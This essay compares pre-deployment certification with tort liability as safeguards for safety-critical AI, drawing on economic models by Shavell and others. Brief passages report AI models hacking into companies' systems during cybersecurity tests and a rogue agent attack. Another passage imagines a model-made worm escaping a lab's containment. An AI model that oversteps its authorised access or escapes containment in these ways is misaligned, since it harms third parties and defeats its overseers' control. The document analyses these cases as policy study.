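# Certification before deployment and tort liability after harm as safeguards for safety-critical AI

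## Approval before use and damages after harm

Certification and tort liability are two legal means of controlling products and machines that can kill people. Certification takes place before use, when a regulator, or a private body it has authorised, examines a system and finds that it meets a safety standard. Tort liability lets a person who has been harmed sue in a civil court, which can order whoever wrongfully caused the injury to pay. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have been subject to some mixture of the two for decades. Legislators in the United States and Europe are now working out what mixture suits artificial intelligence, and whether the threat of lawsuits could make approval unnecessary.

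### Safety-critical systems and the people they endanger

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure could kill or injure people or cause very large damage. The label depends on how bad a failure would be, regardless of how often failures happen. In *Safety Critical Systems*, the computer scientist Knight gave medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as the familiar examples, and expected such systems to become more common and more powerful. IEEE's *Safety Critical* defines the term by consequences severe enough that developers must produce special evidence of reliability before deployment.

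AI systems can fail in very different ways. A self-driving car that misjudges a pedestrian's path does its damage in a second, in public, and leaves behind a wreck and a data log. When software that reads scans for tumours wrongly clears a patient, the patient may learn of the mistake a year later or never, and a doctor may have agreed with the software. A frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time) has many uses and can fail in many ways. A criminal could use one to attack a hospital's computers. A model could also act outside its developer's control, as has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI revealed a rogue attack by one of its own agents, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*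 (2026).

The people at risk often have no dealings with the company that made the system. Economists use the term externality for a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that the company or person responsible does not pay. Suppose a developer could spend $100,000 on tests that would cut the chance of a $50 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The tests would save the public $250,000 on average, but the developer would gain nothing from them if the loss fell entirely on strangers. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that buyers who fully understood a product's risks would pay less for a dangerous one, so its maker would have reason to improve it even without the law. Strangers cannot influence the maker this way because they are not buying the product. Externalities can also be positive. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort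 Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that AI development benefits people who pay nothing for it, so a law that charged developers for every harm could discourage some useful work.

### Three points at which law can act

The law can make a company take account of these costs before it acts, after it acts, or after someone is hurt. Shavell (2003) makes this division in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, and van der Merwe and colleagues apply much the same one to AI developers.

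Approval regulation forbids a company to sell or deploy a product until a regulator permits it, just as a restaurant may not open until it has passed an inspection. The law usually makes this permission depend on a certificate, which is a finding about the product's safety. A company may also seek a certificate that no law requires because its customers or insurers want one. Some industries instead use self-certification, in which the maker declares that the product meets the standard and the regulator checks afterwards. Most of the regulator's power then applies after the product is on the market.

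Penalties apply after a violation, whether or not it caused harm. If the law requires hotels to install sprinklers, a city can fine a hotel that has none, even if it has never had a fire. Such a rule requires no prior approval. California's frontier AI law works roughly this way. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam in *United States*, but they need no permit to release a model.

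Damages come last, after harm has occurred, and the victim normally starts the process. Shavell treats who starts the process as a separate feature of the system and thinks it explains a good deal. Someone hit by a car, or by an object that falls from a crane, usually knows whom to blame, and the prospect of compensation gives them a reason to come forward. Few people could get inside a nuclear plant, let alone judge its design, so the state employs inspectors. Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs by granting an injunction, an order that a private party obtains to stop a dangerous activity. But injunctions suit dangers that neighbours can recognise for themselves, such as vicious dogs or foul smells, unlike a flaw inside an AI model.

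### A tort claim, step by step

van der Merwe and colleagues imagine the following case. Researchers at an AI company, assessing what a new model can do, prompt it to create a sophisticated computer worm. The worm exploits a hole in the company's containment, escapes the test environment, spreads to millions of machines and causes heavy property damage. Suppose that one victim is a factory whose control computers the worm ruined, at a cost of $3 million, and that the factory sues.

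In the United States, tort law is mostly state law that judges have made case by case, so the details vary. The default rule is negligence, under which a company pays only for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things a claimant must prove: a duty, a breach of that duty, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury.

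The factory can establish a duty of care with little trouble. Everyone owes reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, so the factory need not have been a customer. An employer is liable for what its staff do in the course of their work, so the factory can sue the company without suing the researchers.

Breach is harder to prove, because the factory must show that the containment fell short of what a reasonably careful developer would have used. The court will hear experts and look at what other developers do. A company that ignored a common industry safety standard is in a weak position, and violating a safety statute may be enough to establish breach.

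Causation requires that the damage would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them is direct enough, which generally means that the company could have anticipated this sort of harm. Causation may be the hardest step with AI. A victim whose bank login was stolen may never discover that an AI system played a part. If a criminal had written the worm with a model already on the market, the developer would argue that the criminal, not the model, caused the loss. American courts have split over much the same argument in suits against gun manufacturers.

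If the factory proves all this, it receives compensatory damages, here the $3 million. A court may add punitive damages to punish egregious conduct, though statutes and the Constitution limit the amount. Courts are reluctant to compensate purely economic loss, so a shop that only lost sales while the factory was idle might recover nothing. Most viable claims settle, and those that go to judgment can take years.

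Strict liability does not require proof of breach, so the company pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law reserves this rule mainly for abnormally dangerous activities such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, but they note that courts hesitate to add activities to the list and seldom apply the rule to a dangerous object once it has left the maker's possession. The worm escaped from the developer's own laboratory, so possession would not be an obstacle for the factory, but the courts' general reluctance to extend the rule would be.

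The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines product liability as the liability of a manufacturer or seller for injury that its product causes to a buyer or a third party. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The factory's claim would fail because the AI company had not sold anything. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car because of faulty software has a much better claim, and need not show which engineer was careless. Whether a frontier model is a "product" is unsettled. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product, and the most common answer was that it is not unless it forms part of a physical object. Lawyers also disagree about how strict product liability is. The Congressional Research Service presents it as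 a leading example of strict liability, while van der Merwe and colleagues call it a mixture, some of it close to negligence, that differs from state to state.

### A certification, step by step

In certification, the maker must show that its product is safe before anyone has been hurt. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) procedure for a new airliner is a useful model because it contains every stage of certification.

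An aircraft manufacturer applies for a type certificate for its design, and the FAA decides which airworthiness standards the design has to meet. If the aircraft has a novel feature that the standards do not address, the agency writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then submits drawings, calculations, and the results of ground and flight tests as evidence. FAA engineers, along with company employees to whom the agency has delegated part of the work, compare this evidence with each requirement. If they are satisfied, the FAA issues the certificate. The factory and each aircraft it produces need separate approvals.

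The FAA's role continues after certification. The manufacturer must report serious failures, and when the FAA finds an unsafe condition it can issue an airworthiness directive requiring owners to inspect or repair their aircraft. As a last resort, it can ground a fleet, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

Certifiers can be private firms as well as public agencies. In the European Union, makers of higher-risk medical devices, including some diagnostic software, submit their evidence to a "notified body", usually a private firm, that a national authority has designated.

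### What each method depends on

Approval requirements apply to every maker, however careful, before anyone is hurt. But a certifier who does not know which failures matter will ask for the wrong tests, and may pass a dangerous design or hold back a safe one. Shavell suggests that regulators have adapted by regulating only what they can judge with fair confidence and check cheaply. For example, they require a hotel to have sprinklers but do not normally regulate how much wood it keeps in the basement.

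Liability requires less foresight from the state than certification does, because an accident is itself evidence of danger and a court can examine the facts of that one event. In Shavell's example of an exposed live wire, the state may not know how likely anyone is to step on it, but it can make the owner pay if someone does and leave the owner to consider that risk.

Liability prevents accidents only through the damages a company expects to pay. Those depend on the chance of an accident, the chance that victims will trace the harm and sue, and how much the company could actually pay. The abstract of *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) describes regulation as limited by the regulator's lack of knowledge, and liability as limited because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay in full. Either could therefore be the better instrument. Van der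 Merwe and colleagues warn that the developers who push ahead fastest under a liability regime may be those who wrongly believe their models are safe, because the threat of damages deters them least. A mandatory check does not rely on the developer's own judgment of whether its model is safe.

Tort law also compensates victims, but ordinary insurance does so for less. Shavell cites estimates that the legal and other administrative costs of the tort system come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. The case for tort as a safeguard therefore rests largely on the accidents it prevents.

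Established industries combine the two methods in different proportions. Frontier AI models are subject to liability but, so far, to no formal approval. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, developers may choose to give the federal government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but how voluntary the arrangement is in practice is debatable. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. In June Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.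 Anthropic explained in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* that the government used export controls, which are trade law rather than a safety approval process. Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI statute. The European Union requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm, but it does not require approval before release either.

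The table gives the position in the United States.

| System | Who approves it before use | Whom victims can sue |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The FAA certifies the design, the factory and each aircraft | Manufacturer, parts makers, airline |
| Nuclear reactors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses construction and operation | Chiefly the operator, under the special liability and insurance scheme of the Price-Anderson Act |
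| Medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration approves or clears most higher-risk devices; most low-risk ones need no review | Manufacturer (though federal law displaces many claims over fully approved devices), doctor, hospital |
| Cars | Nobody: the manufacturer self-certifies, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration checks afterwards | Manufacturer, seller, driver |
| Frontier models | Nobody: federal testing before release is voluntary | Developer, and possibly the business or person using the model; courts have decided few cases |

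## What economic models say about using one instrument or both

Economists usually compare safety regulation with tort liability using four questions from Shavell's (1984) *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability suits activities whose operators understand the danger better than regulators do, can pay for the harm they might cause, and can expect to be sued for it. Regulation suits activities with the opposite features.

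Shavell uses a homeowner felling a tree as an example of a risk suited to liability. The homeowner knows more about the tree and the neighbour's garage than any agency could, the damage would be modest, and it would be clear who caused it. Liability works less well in other cases. A collapsing dam could do more damage than its owner could pay for. Lung cancer may appear long after exposure to asbestos, and the patient may be unable to show whether it came from work, medical X-rays or natural causes. Some pollution does so little damage to each victim that nobody finds a lawsuit worthwhile.

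Liability tends to cost less to run than regulation. Lawsuits are expensive, but they arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator must spend money examining safe companies as well as dangerous ones. Shavell concluded that society had divided activities between the two systems in a broadly sensible way. This means that practice roughly matches theory, but it doesn't show how many accidents either system has prevented.

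### How the two instruments combine

To find out what happens when both apply, Shavell turned the first three questions into a mathematical model and left administrative cost aside. Let x be the amount a company spends on care and h the harm that an accident would do. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the company spends more, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Society wants the smallest total of care and expected harm:

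x + p(x)h

The combined cost of care and expected harm is lowest when a company's last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A company that could do more harm should therefore spend more on care.

Under liability alone, the company considers only what it expects to pay. If y is the value of its assets and q is the chance that victims sue, it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

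where min(h, y) is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller. Take a company that has $80,000, could cause $100,000 of harm, and faces a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit if it does. It cannot lose more than $80,000, and it discounts that by a tenth, so it spends only as much as would suit a danger of $72,000. Companies spend the ideal amount only if a lawsuit is certain and their assets cover the harm. But each company knows its own h, so the more dangerous ones still spend more, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

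A regulator can require any company to spend a given amount before it operates, even if the company could pay little in damages. But in the model, the regulator knows only how h varies across the industry, not how dangerous each company is, so it must set one standard, s, for all of them. The best s is the amount that would suit a company of average danger, so safer companies spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

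When both instruments apply, each company spends the larger of s and the amount that liability induces.

### A worked example

Shavell illustrated the model with an industry in which the harm from an accident, h, is equally likely to be any thousand-dollar amount from $10,000 to $100,000. If a company spends x dollars on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra dollar removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. Care is ideal when the last dollar spent saves one dollar of expected harm, which happens at x = 10 × ln(0.1h). Ideal care is $69.08 for the company with the least potential harm and $92.10 for the company with the most. The average harm is $55,000, so the best uniform standard is 10 × ln(5,500), or $86.12.

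The table shows how the best standard changes when companies also face liability.

| Each company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after an accident | Best standard alongside liability | Companies that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

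The standard falls to $70 in the first case because liability already leads most companies to spend more than that. The regulator can therefore choose the amount that best suits the rest, which could cause $10,000, $11,000 or $12,000 of harm. Their average potential harm is $11,000, for which ideal care is 10 × ln(1,100), or $70. In the second case, the companies that still need the standard are those that could cause up to $30,000 of harm. Their average is $20,000, which gives a standard of $76.

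This method breaks down when the chance of a lawsuit is 50 per cent, because a company that expects to pay only half the time behaves as though its harm were half as large. If the regulator designs a standard only for companies that could cause up to $40,000 in harm, the standard should suit their average harm of $25,000. But a company that could cause $41,000 spends only what would suit $20,500, so the standard would force it to spend more too. Including that company raises the average and therefore the standard, which then affects more companies. This continues until the standard covers the whole industry and is back at $86.12. Liability alone would lead even the most dangerous company to spend only $80.06, so it adds nothing to the standard.

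In the same example, which instrument works better alone depends on companies' assets and the chance of a lawsuit. Under the $86.12 standard alone, the cost of care plus expected harm averages $96.12 per company. With $80,000 of assets and a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit, liability alone lowers that average to $94.73, close to the minimum possible of $94.62. Adding the $70 standard lowers it by only about another tenth of a cent. With $60,000 of assets and a 50 per cent chance of a lawsuit, the average under liability alone is $99.44, which is worse than under the $86.12 standard alone.

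Shavell proved in a general model that the best choice of instruments depends on how much of the harm companies expect to pay for. Liability alone is best if they expect to pay in full. If they expect to pay somewhat less, the law should use both instruments and set the regulatory standard lower than it would without liability. If they expect to pay much less, regulation alone does as well as both together. A company that could cause harm many times its assets belongs in this last group. The model covers only prevention, so liability might still be worth keeping in such cases to compensate victims.

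The model's assumption of a uniform standard puts regulation at a disadvantage. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, point out that regulation need not impose the same rule on everyone. The FAA, for example, sets special conditions for novel aircraft. A regulator that learns something about each company's h can avoid part of the loss from a uniform standard, but it incurs inspection costs that the model leaves out.

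### When only the regulator knows part of the risk

Companies in the basic model understand their own risks perfectly. Shavell then relaxed this assumption by splitting the harm into two parts. Each company knows the part that depends on its own circumstances, which can be anything from $0 to $90,000. Only the regulator knows the other part, which is the same for every company and may be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The companies know only that these three values are equally likely, so they plan for about $10,000.

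Regulation alone would call for a standard of $84.12, $86.12 or $87.80, depending on the value. All three do worse than liability alone when companies have $80,000 and face a 90 per cent chance of a lawsuit. The best combination again uses a lower standard:

- If the hidden harm is $20,000, the standard should be $81. Every company underestimates the danger, and the safest are furthest out in proportion: a company with no harm of its own plans for $10,000 and poses $20,000. The standard affects about three companies in ten, all at the safer end.
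- If the hidden harm is $10,000, the companies' estimate is right on average and the standard should be $70, as in the basic example.
- If there is no hidden harm, the companies already spend more than enough because they fear a danger that does not exist. The regulator should require nothing.

This argument for regulation assumes that the regulator cannot pass on what it knows. If it could publish that information, liability would be enough to make companies adjust their care. Shavell defended the assumption by arguing that some information about risk is too complex or technical to convey. A government might also keep information secret from developers, such as intelligence about groups trying to misuse AI, although developers will often know more than the government about their own models.

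### Companies that cannot pay, and lenient standards

The limit on assets matters most for catastrophic harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company with $30,000 treats an accident costing $100,000 as it would treat one costing $30,000, and therefore takes too little care. It may also take up an activity that it should avoid. For example, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility could lose no more than its $100 million. Insurance is a poor bargain for such companies. If the company with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

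Negligence works better than strict liability when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, because the company can avoid damages by taking enough care. Under the worked example's formula, the ideal amount to spend on care against a $100,000 harm is $92.10. Under strict liability, a company that has $40,000 and is certain to be sued would spend $82.94 on care and expect to pay $10 in damages, a total of $92.94. Under negligence, it can spend $92.10 and owe no damages, so it takes ideal care even though it could not pay for the harm. A company with $30,000 would spend less than the ideal amount, because that lowers its expected total to $90.06.

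De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci found that a fairly lenient regulation can be enough to correct this second company's behavior. If a regulator requires at least $88 of care, a company that spends exactly $88 still falls short of what the court requires and faces expected damages of $4.52, for a total of $92.52. Its cheapest lawful choice is now to spend $92.10 and owe nothing. Any minimum between about $87.21 and $92.10 has the same result, so the regulator does not need to know the ideal amount exactly. The regulation rules out extreme carelessness, and the threat of liability then leads the company to make up the smaller shortfall that remains.

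They offered this to explain a common legal pattern. Most American courts treat a violation of a safety regulation as negligence in itself, but do not accept compliance as a complete defence. This makes sense if regulators deliberately set minimum standards and judges expect more. The regulator can also enforce less strictly, since the fear of damages gives firms part of their incentive to comply. It may not need to regulate every precaution. On a ship, for example, radar makes a wreck less likely and lifeboats reduce the number of deaths. If the shipowner has enough assets, requiring only lifeboats may be enough, because the threat of liability will then lead the owner to install radar too.

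The argument has two limits. First, it relies on negligence. Under strict liability, a low minimum works only if care also reduces the size of the harm. If care affects only the probability of an accident, no amount of it exempts the company from damages, and the company will do no more than the regulation requires. Second, when the possible harm is many times what a company owns, the regulator has to be almost as demanding as the judge and needs to know almost exactly how much care is right. With assets of $5,000 against the same $100,000 harm, a minimum works only if it lies between about $91.58 and $92.10.

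### Uncertain courts

A company can aim for the negligence standard only if it has some idea of where a court will set it. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) studied companies that are uncertain about the standard. They assumed that companies could pay damages and that victims would sue, so that any failure of liability would come from that uncertainty.

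An extra dollar of care then benefits the company in two ways. It makes an accident less likely, though this is worth less to a company that might escape liability anyway. It also makes a court more likely to find that the company was careful enough. If there is only slight doubt about the standard of care, a little more care makes a favourable verdict nearly certain, so companies spend more than the ideal amount. If the court might demand almost anything, a little more care hardly changes the likely verdict, and companies spend too little. In an earlier working paper under the same title, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) gave car accidents as an example of slight doubt and genetic engineering as an example of great doubt. Frontier AI looks much more like genetic engineering, since courts have decided few cases about it.

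A regulatory minimum helps where companies spend too little on care. Kolstad and colleagues assumed that a company would never expect a court to accept less than the regulation requires. The minimum therefore raises the company's estimate of what the court will demand, and the company spends more. For this reason the best minimum is lower than ideal care, as it is in Shavell's model. Where companies already spend too much, a minimum does harm by making them spend even more.

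A good objection to using this model to argue for both instruments is that its regulator knows the ideal level of care and enforces it perfectly, so it could simply require that level and liability would be unnecessary. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci note this. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the proof also needed an additional mild assumption, which they supplied.

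Economic models give reasons to combine the instruments besides uncertainty in the courts. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* considers accidents that kill or seriously injure people, where damages compensate only in part and potential victims can change their own exposure to the risk. Negligence alone is then inefficient, and it may be best to add regulation. This result is relevant to safety-critical systems, whose regulators most want to prevent death and serious injury.

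### Developers who underestimate the risk

In the older models, companies may be poor, hard to sue or unsure of the law, but a company that knows it will pay for all the harm it does generally behaves well. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that is too optimistic about how much harm its AI system will do. The system benefits its users but may harm everyone. The developer can release it to some or all of the population, see what happens, and then decide whether to release it widely or withdraw it.

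If the developer and society agree about the risk, liability leads the developer to make the choices society would want. The developer pays for whatever harm its system does, so its profit equals the net benefit to society.

Now suppose the developer and society disagree about the expected harm. A system would earn its developer $10 million and is worth the same amount to users. Society expects it to cause $15 million of harm, while the developer expects $6 million. The developer accepts that it will have to pay for all the harm and can afford to, but it still expects to make $4 million, so it releases the system. This is a formal version of van der Merwe and colleagues' warning about overconfident developers. Larger damages would deter this developer only if they offset its optimism, and a developer that saw no chance of harm would ignore damages of any size.

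Guerreiro and colleagues considered charging the developer in advance for the harm that society expects. This can work if the regulator knows the developer's beliefs, because the charge has to correct for the developer's optimism, including its optimism about what a trial release will reveal. But the regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and because optimists would owe more, every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

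In their solution, the regulator allows full release at once if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it sets a maximum number of users for a trial, then uses the results to approve wider release or order withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because it controls the number of users directly. An optimistic developer would like a larger trial than the regulator allows, so it goes up to the limit. The regulator would not ban trials completely, because in the model a very small trial does little harm and still has a good chance of producing information. If a release could never be reversed, trials would lose their value, and the regulator would decide once whether the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm.

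In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues considered a developer that cannot pay for all the harm it causes, capping its payments at its revenue. Staged approval still reached the best outcome. Liability for actual harm failed even if everybody agreed about the risk, because the developer ignored losses above the cap.

Companies sometimes restrict a release when no law requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model before any wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as an example of the kind of trial they mean. In their economic model, an unregulated developer will also run a trial if it would bear enough of the harm itself, but it runs trials less often than is best for society and includes too many people in them.

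### Why the 2023 version reached a different conclusion

In the first version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) favoured liability. They concluded that approval alone was not enough and that unlimited liability achieved the best outcome. When developers could pay no more than their revenue, they found that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to that outcome. They also saw an advantage in developers not having to seek approval.

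The 2023 and 2026 models differ partly in whether the developer chooses how novel to make its system. In the 2023 model it does, and a more novel system is more useful but less predictable. Approval can keep a dangerous system from reaching the public, but it cannot stop the developer from designing a riskier system than society would want, because the developer does not pay for harm caused by systems that pass. In the 2026 model, the developer has already designed its system at the start, so approval does not need to influence that choice.

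The 2026 model also changes the developer's beliefs. In the 2023 model, the developer assesses the risk the same way as everyone else, so liability can steer both its design and its release decisions. In the 2026 model, the developer may be more optimistic than others, so liability is no longer reliable.

Real developers choose how novel their systems are and may also be too optimistic, but neither version includes both features. Approval would probably still be needed to stop an optimistic developer from releasing too early, and liability would give developers some reason to design carefully before a regulator sees anything. An optimistic developer would respond to liability less than it should, but that is better than no response. On this reading, the two versions together support combining approval and liability more strongly than either does alone.

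### Regulators who overestimate it

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their finding that liability fails means that it leads to more releases than the regulator thinks wise. They also assume that no developer is more pessimistic than society. The choice of whose beliefs to use matters in the earlier illustration. If the developer was right to expect $6 million of harm, the release would have brought a net benefit of $4 million. Liability would have allowed it, but a regulator who expected $15 million of harm would have refused.

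Staged approval limits the effect of such a mistake. A pessimistic regulator still permits a small trial, and good results may change its mind. But the trial will be smaller than it should be and may reveal nothing, and even a successful trial leaves some uncertainty. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability performs well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators, the two do not disagree much, and courts can enforce damages effectively. They also mention the danger that large companies will influence the regulator in their own interest, but their model does not include it.

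*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a regulator that cares more about consumers than about company profits, as the legal duties of many agencies require. Because of this bias, the regulator investigates too much and is too ready to ban a product without proof of harm. In the model, lawmakers can correct this by limiting its budget for investigations, allowing it to impose large enough fines, and permitting bans without proof only if the expected harm is very large.

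Correcting the regulator, however, leaves the company with no reason to study the danger of its product. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows a product whose effects are unknown, so a company that investigates and finds harm only exposes itself to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans a product whose effects are unknown. The company could avoid the ban by establishing how harmful the product is, but the fine would then take all its profit. Studying the danger also uses money that could go toward getting the product to work. To encourage such research, lawmakers have to leave some inefficiency in place, for example by keeping fines below the maximum.

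This is a serious problem for staged approval, because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer and the regulator both see a trial's findings. The two models are not directly comparable, because the regulator in Figueroa and colleagues' model can act only after a product is on the market, whereas one that controls release can demand evidence first. Even so, a developer that expects bad findings to prevent approval has little reason to look for dangers beyond those the regulator has asked about.

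Figueroa and colleagues conclude that the party that can investigate more cheaply should take the lead. They assign investigation mainly to regulators in aerospace, because methods for evaluating harm are well established and companies need their scarce talent for innovation. They assign it to companies for digital platforms, which regulators find hard to assess. However, a company competing for a whole market does less safety research than a monopolist would, although several companies together may do more.

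### Ordinary accidents and extreme ones

A single product may call for different instruments for different kinds of harm. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, studied products such as self-driving vehicles, in which the manufacturer decides how much control to give the AI and how much to spend on making it safer. The AI can cause ordinary accidents, as a human driver can, and it may also carry a small risk of harm so large that making the company pay in full is impractical.

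They found that setting damages for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can benefit society, even if the manufacturer also cuts its research. A manufacturer that expects these higher damages gives the AI less control, which helps offset the extreme harm for which it will never pay in full. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for punitive damages on related grounds.

How well this works depends on the kind of safety research. If the research reduces the AI's risks across the board, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both research and AI control. Research aimed only at the extreme risk is harder to encourage. Its main benefit is preventing a disaster for which the company would pay only a fraction of the cost, and higher damages for ordinary crashes do not reward it. Chen and Hua concluded in the 2024 paper that liability could not achieve full efficiency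 here. In the version the *Economic Journal* published in 2026, they also find that regulation limiting the extreme risk can perform better.

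## Liability when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay

Shavell's examples use small sums, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer that could cause trillions of dollars in harm. It gives a rough measure of how much extra risk such a company would accept if having to pay damages were its only reason to be careful.

### How much extra risk a developer would accept

Suppose that a developer that spends x on care has a probability p(x) = e^(−bx) of causing a catastrophe. This is the form Shavell used, and b measures how far each extra dollar reduces the risk. If the developer stands to lose L in a catastrophe, it minimises

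x + e^(−bx) · L

It keeps spending until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss, which happens when b · e^(−bx) · L = 1. Since e^(−bx) is the probability itself, the developer ends up with

p = 1/(bL)

The probability of harm that a developer accepts is inversely proportional to L, the amount it stands to lose. Society bears the whole harm, H, so the ideal probability is 1/(bH), where b depends on how expensive safety is. The developer accepts H/L times that probability, whatever the value of b. A developer worth $1.75 trillion that could cause $10 trillion of harm therefore accepts about 5.7 times the ideal probability. American regulators value a life at about $10 million (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*), so $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths.

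The table is based on the assumptions that the possible harm is $10 trillion and that each extra $1 billion spent on care removes about a tenth of the remaining risk.

| What the developer stands to lose | Spending on care | Probability it accepts | Multiple of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion (the full harm) | $69.1 billion | 0.1% | 1 |
| $1.75 trillion | $51.6 billion | 0.57% | 5.7 |
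| $500 billion | $39.1 billion | 2% | 20 |
| $100 billion | $23.0 billion | 10% | 100 |

The developer worth $1.75 trillion saves about $17 billion on care and adds about $47 billion to the expected harm.

The lower rows may be closer to the truth, because victims could not collect a company's stock market value. That value mostly reflects expected future profits, and a company that had just caused a catastrophe could expect few. Lenders with a claim on its data centres would be paid before most victims. Insurance would add little. Gabriel Weil told Filan in 2024 that liability policies tended to stop at around $10 billion.

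The figure of 5.7 depends on the assumption that each dollar of safety spending removes the same share of the remaining risk. If returns diminish faster, as with p(x) = 1/(1 + bx), the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of what the developer stands to lose, and the multiple falls to about 2.4. The calculation measures only the effect of the threat of damages, and executives have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, such as their own survival.

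### What the victims of a catastrophe would have to prove

These figures also assume that victims always sue and win. A developer that expected to escape liability half the time would accept twice the probability of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues' worm escaped from the developer's own laboratory, which made the factory's claim fairly simple. A negligence claim against the developer would be harder if attackers used a frontier model to shut down the electricity grid in several states and the families of hospital patients who died sued.

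The families would have to prove that the attackers used this model and could not have carried out the attack without it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), attackers can run a copy on their own computers and leave the developer no record. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the need to prove causation therefore favours the riskier kind of release. The families would also have to link the deaths to the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a round of testing, for example, they would have to show that the test would have led it to withhold the model or add a safeguard that would have stopped the attack.

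Courts have sometimes made causation easier to prove. They relaxed the rules for asbestos victims, who could rarely show whose fibres had made them ill. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court accepted that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects families with strong evidence of carelessness to benefit from similar leniency. However, some chains of events are too long for any court to impose liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines Chinese laboratories learning from a model that Meta has published, OpenAI hurrying to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model causing harm, for which Meta would not be liable.

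The developer would also blame the attackers, as gun manufacturers blame criminals. Courts have protected some sellers from such claims, holding for example that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. AI developers are in a weaker position than car dealers because several have publicly promised to guard against severe misuse. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible to exempt them from all liability for such misuse, but thinks judges may need to limit the duty carefully.

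Negligence covers only foreseeable risks, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer cannot anticipate every abuse. But the worst abuses are the ones developers have predicted. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. OpenAI would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. Each publicised incident also makes similar ones easier to foresee.

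Judges can stop a claim before it reaches a jury by ruling that the defendant owed no duty of care. One accepted reason is that liability would have intolerable consequences for the community. California's Supreme Court relied partly on this in 2023, when it ruled that an employer owed no duty to a woman who said she caught COVID-19 from her husband after he was infected at work. A developer facing claims from millions of people could argue that paying them would destroy a company whose models hospitals and banks depend on, and this argument becomes stronger as the harm grows.

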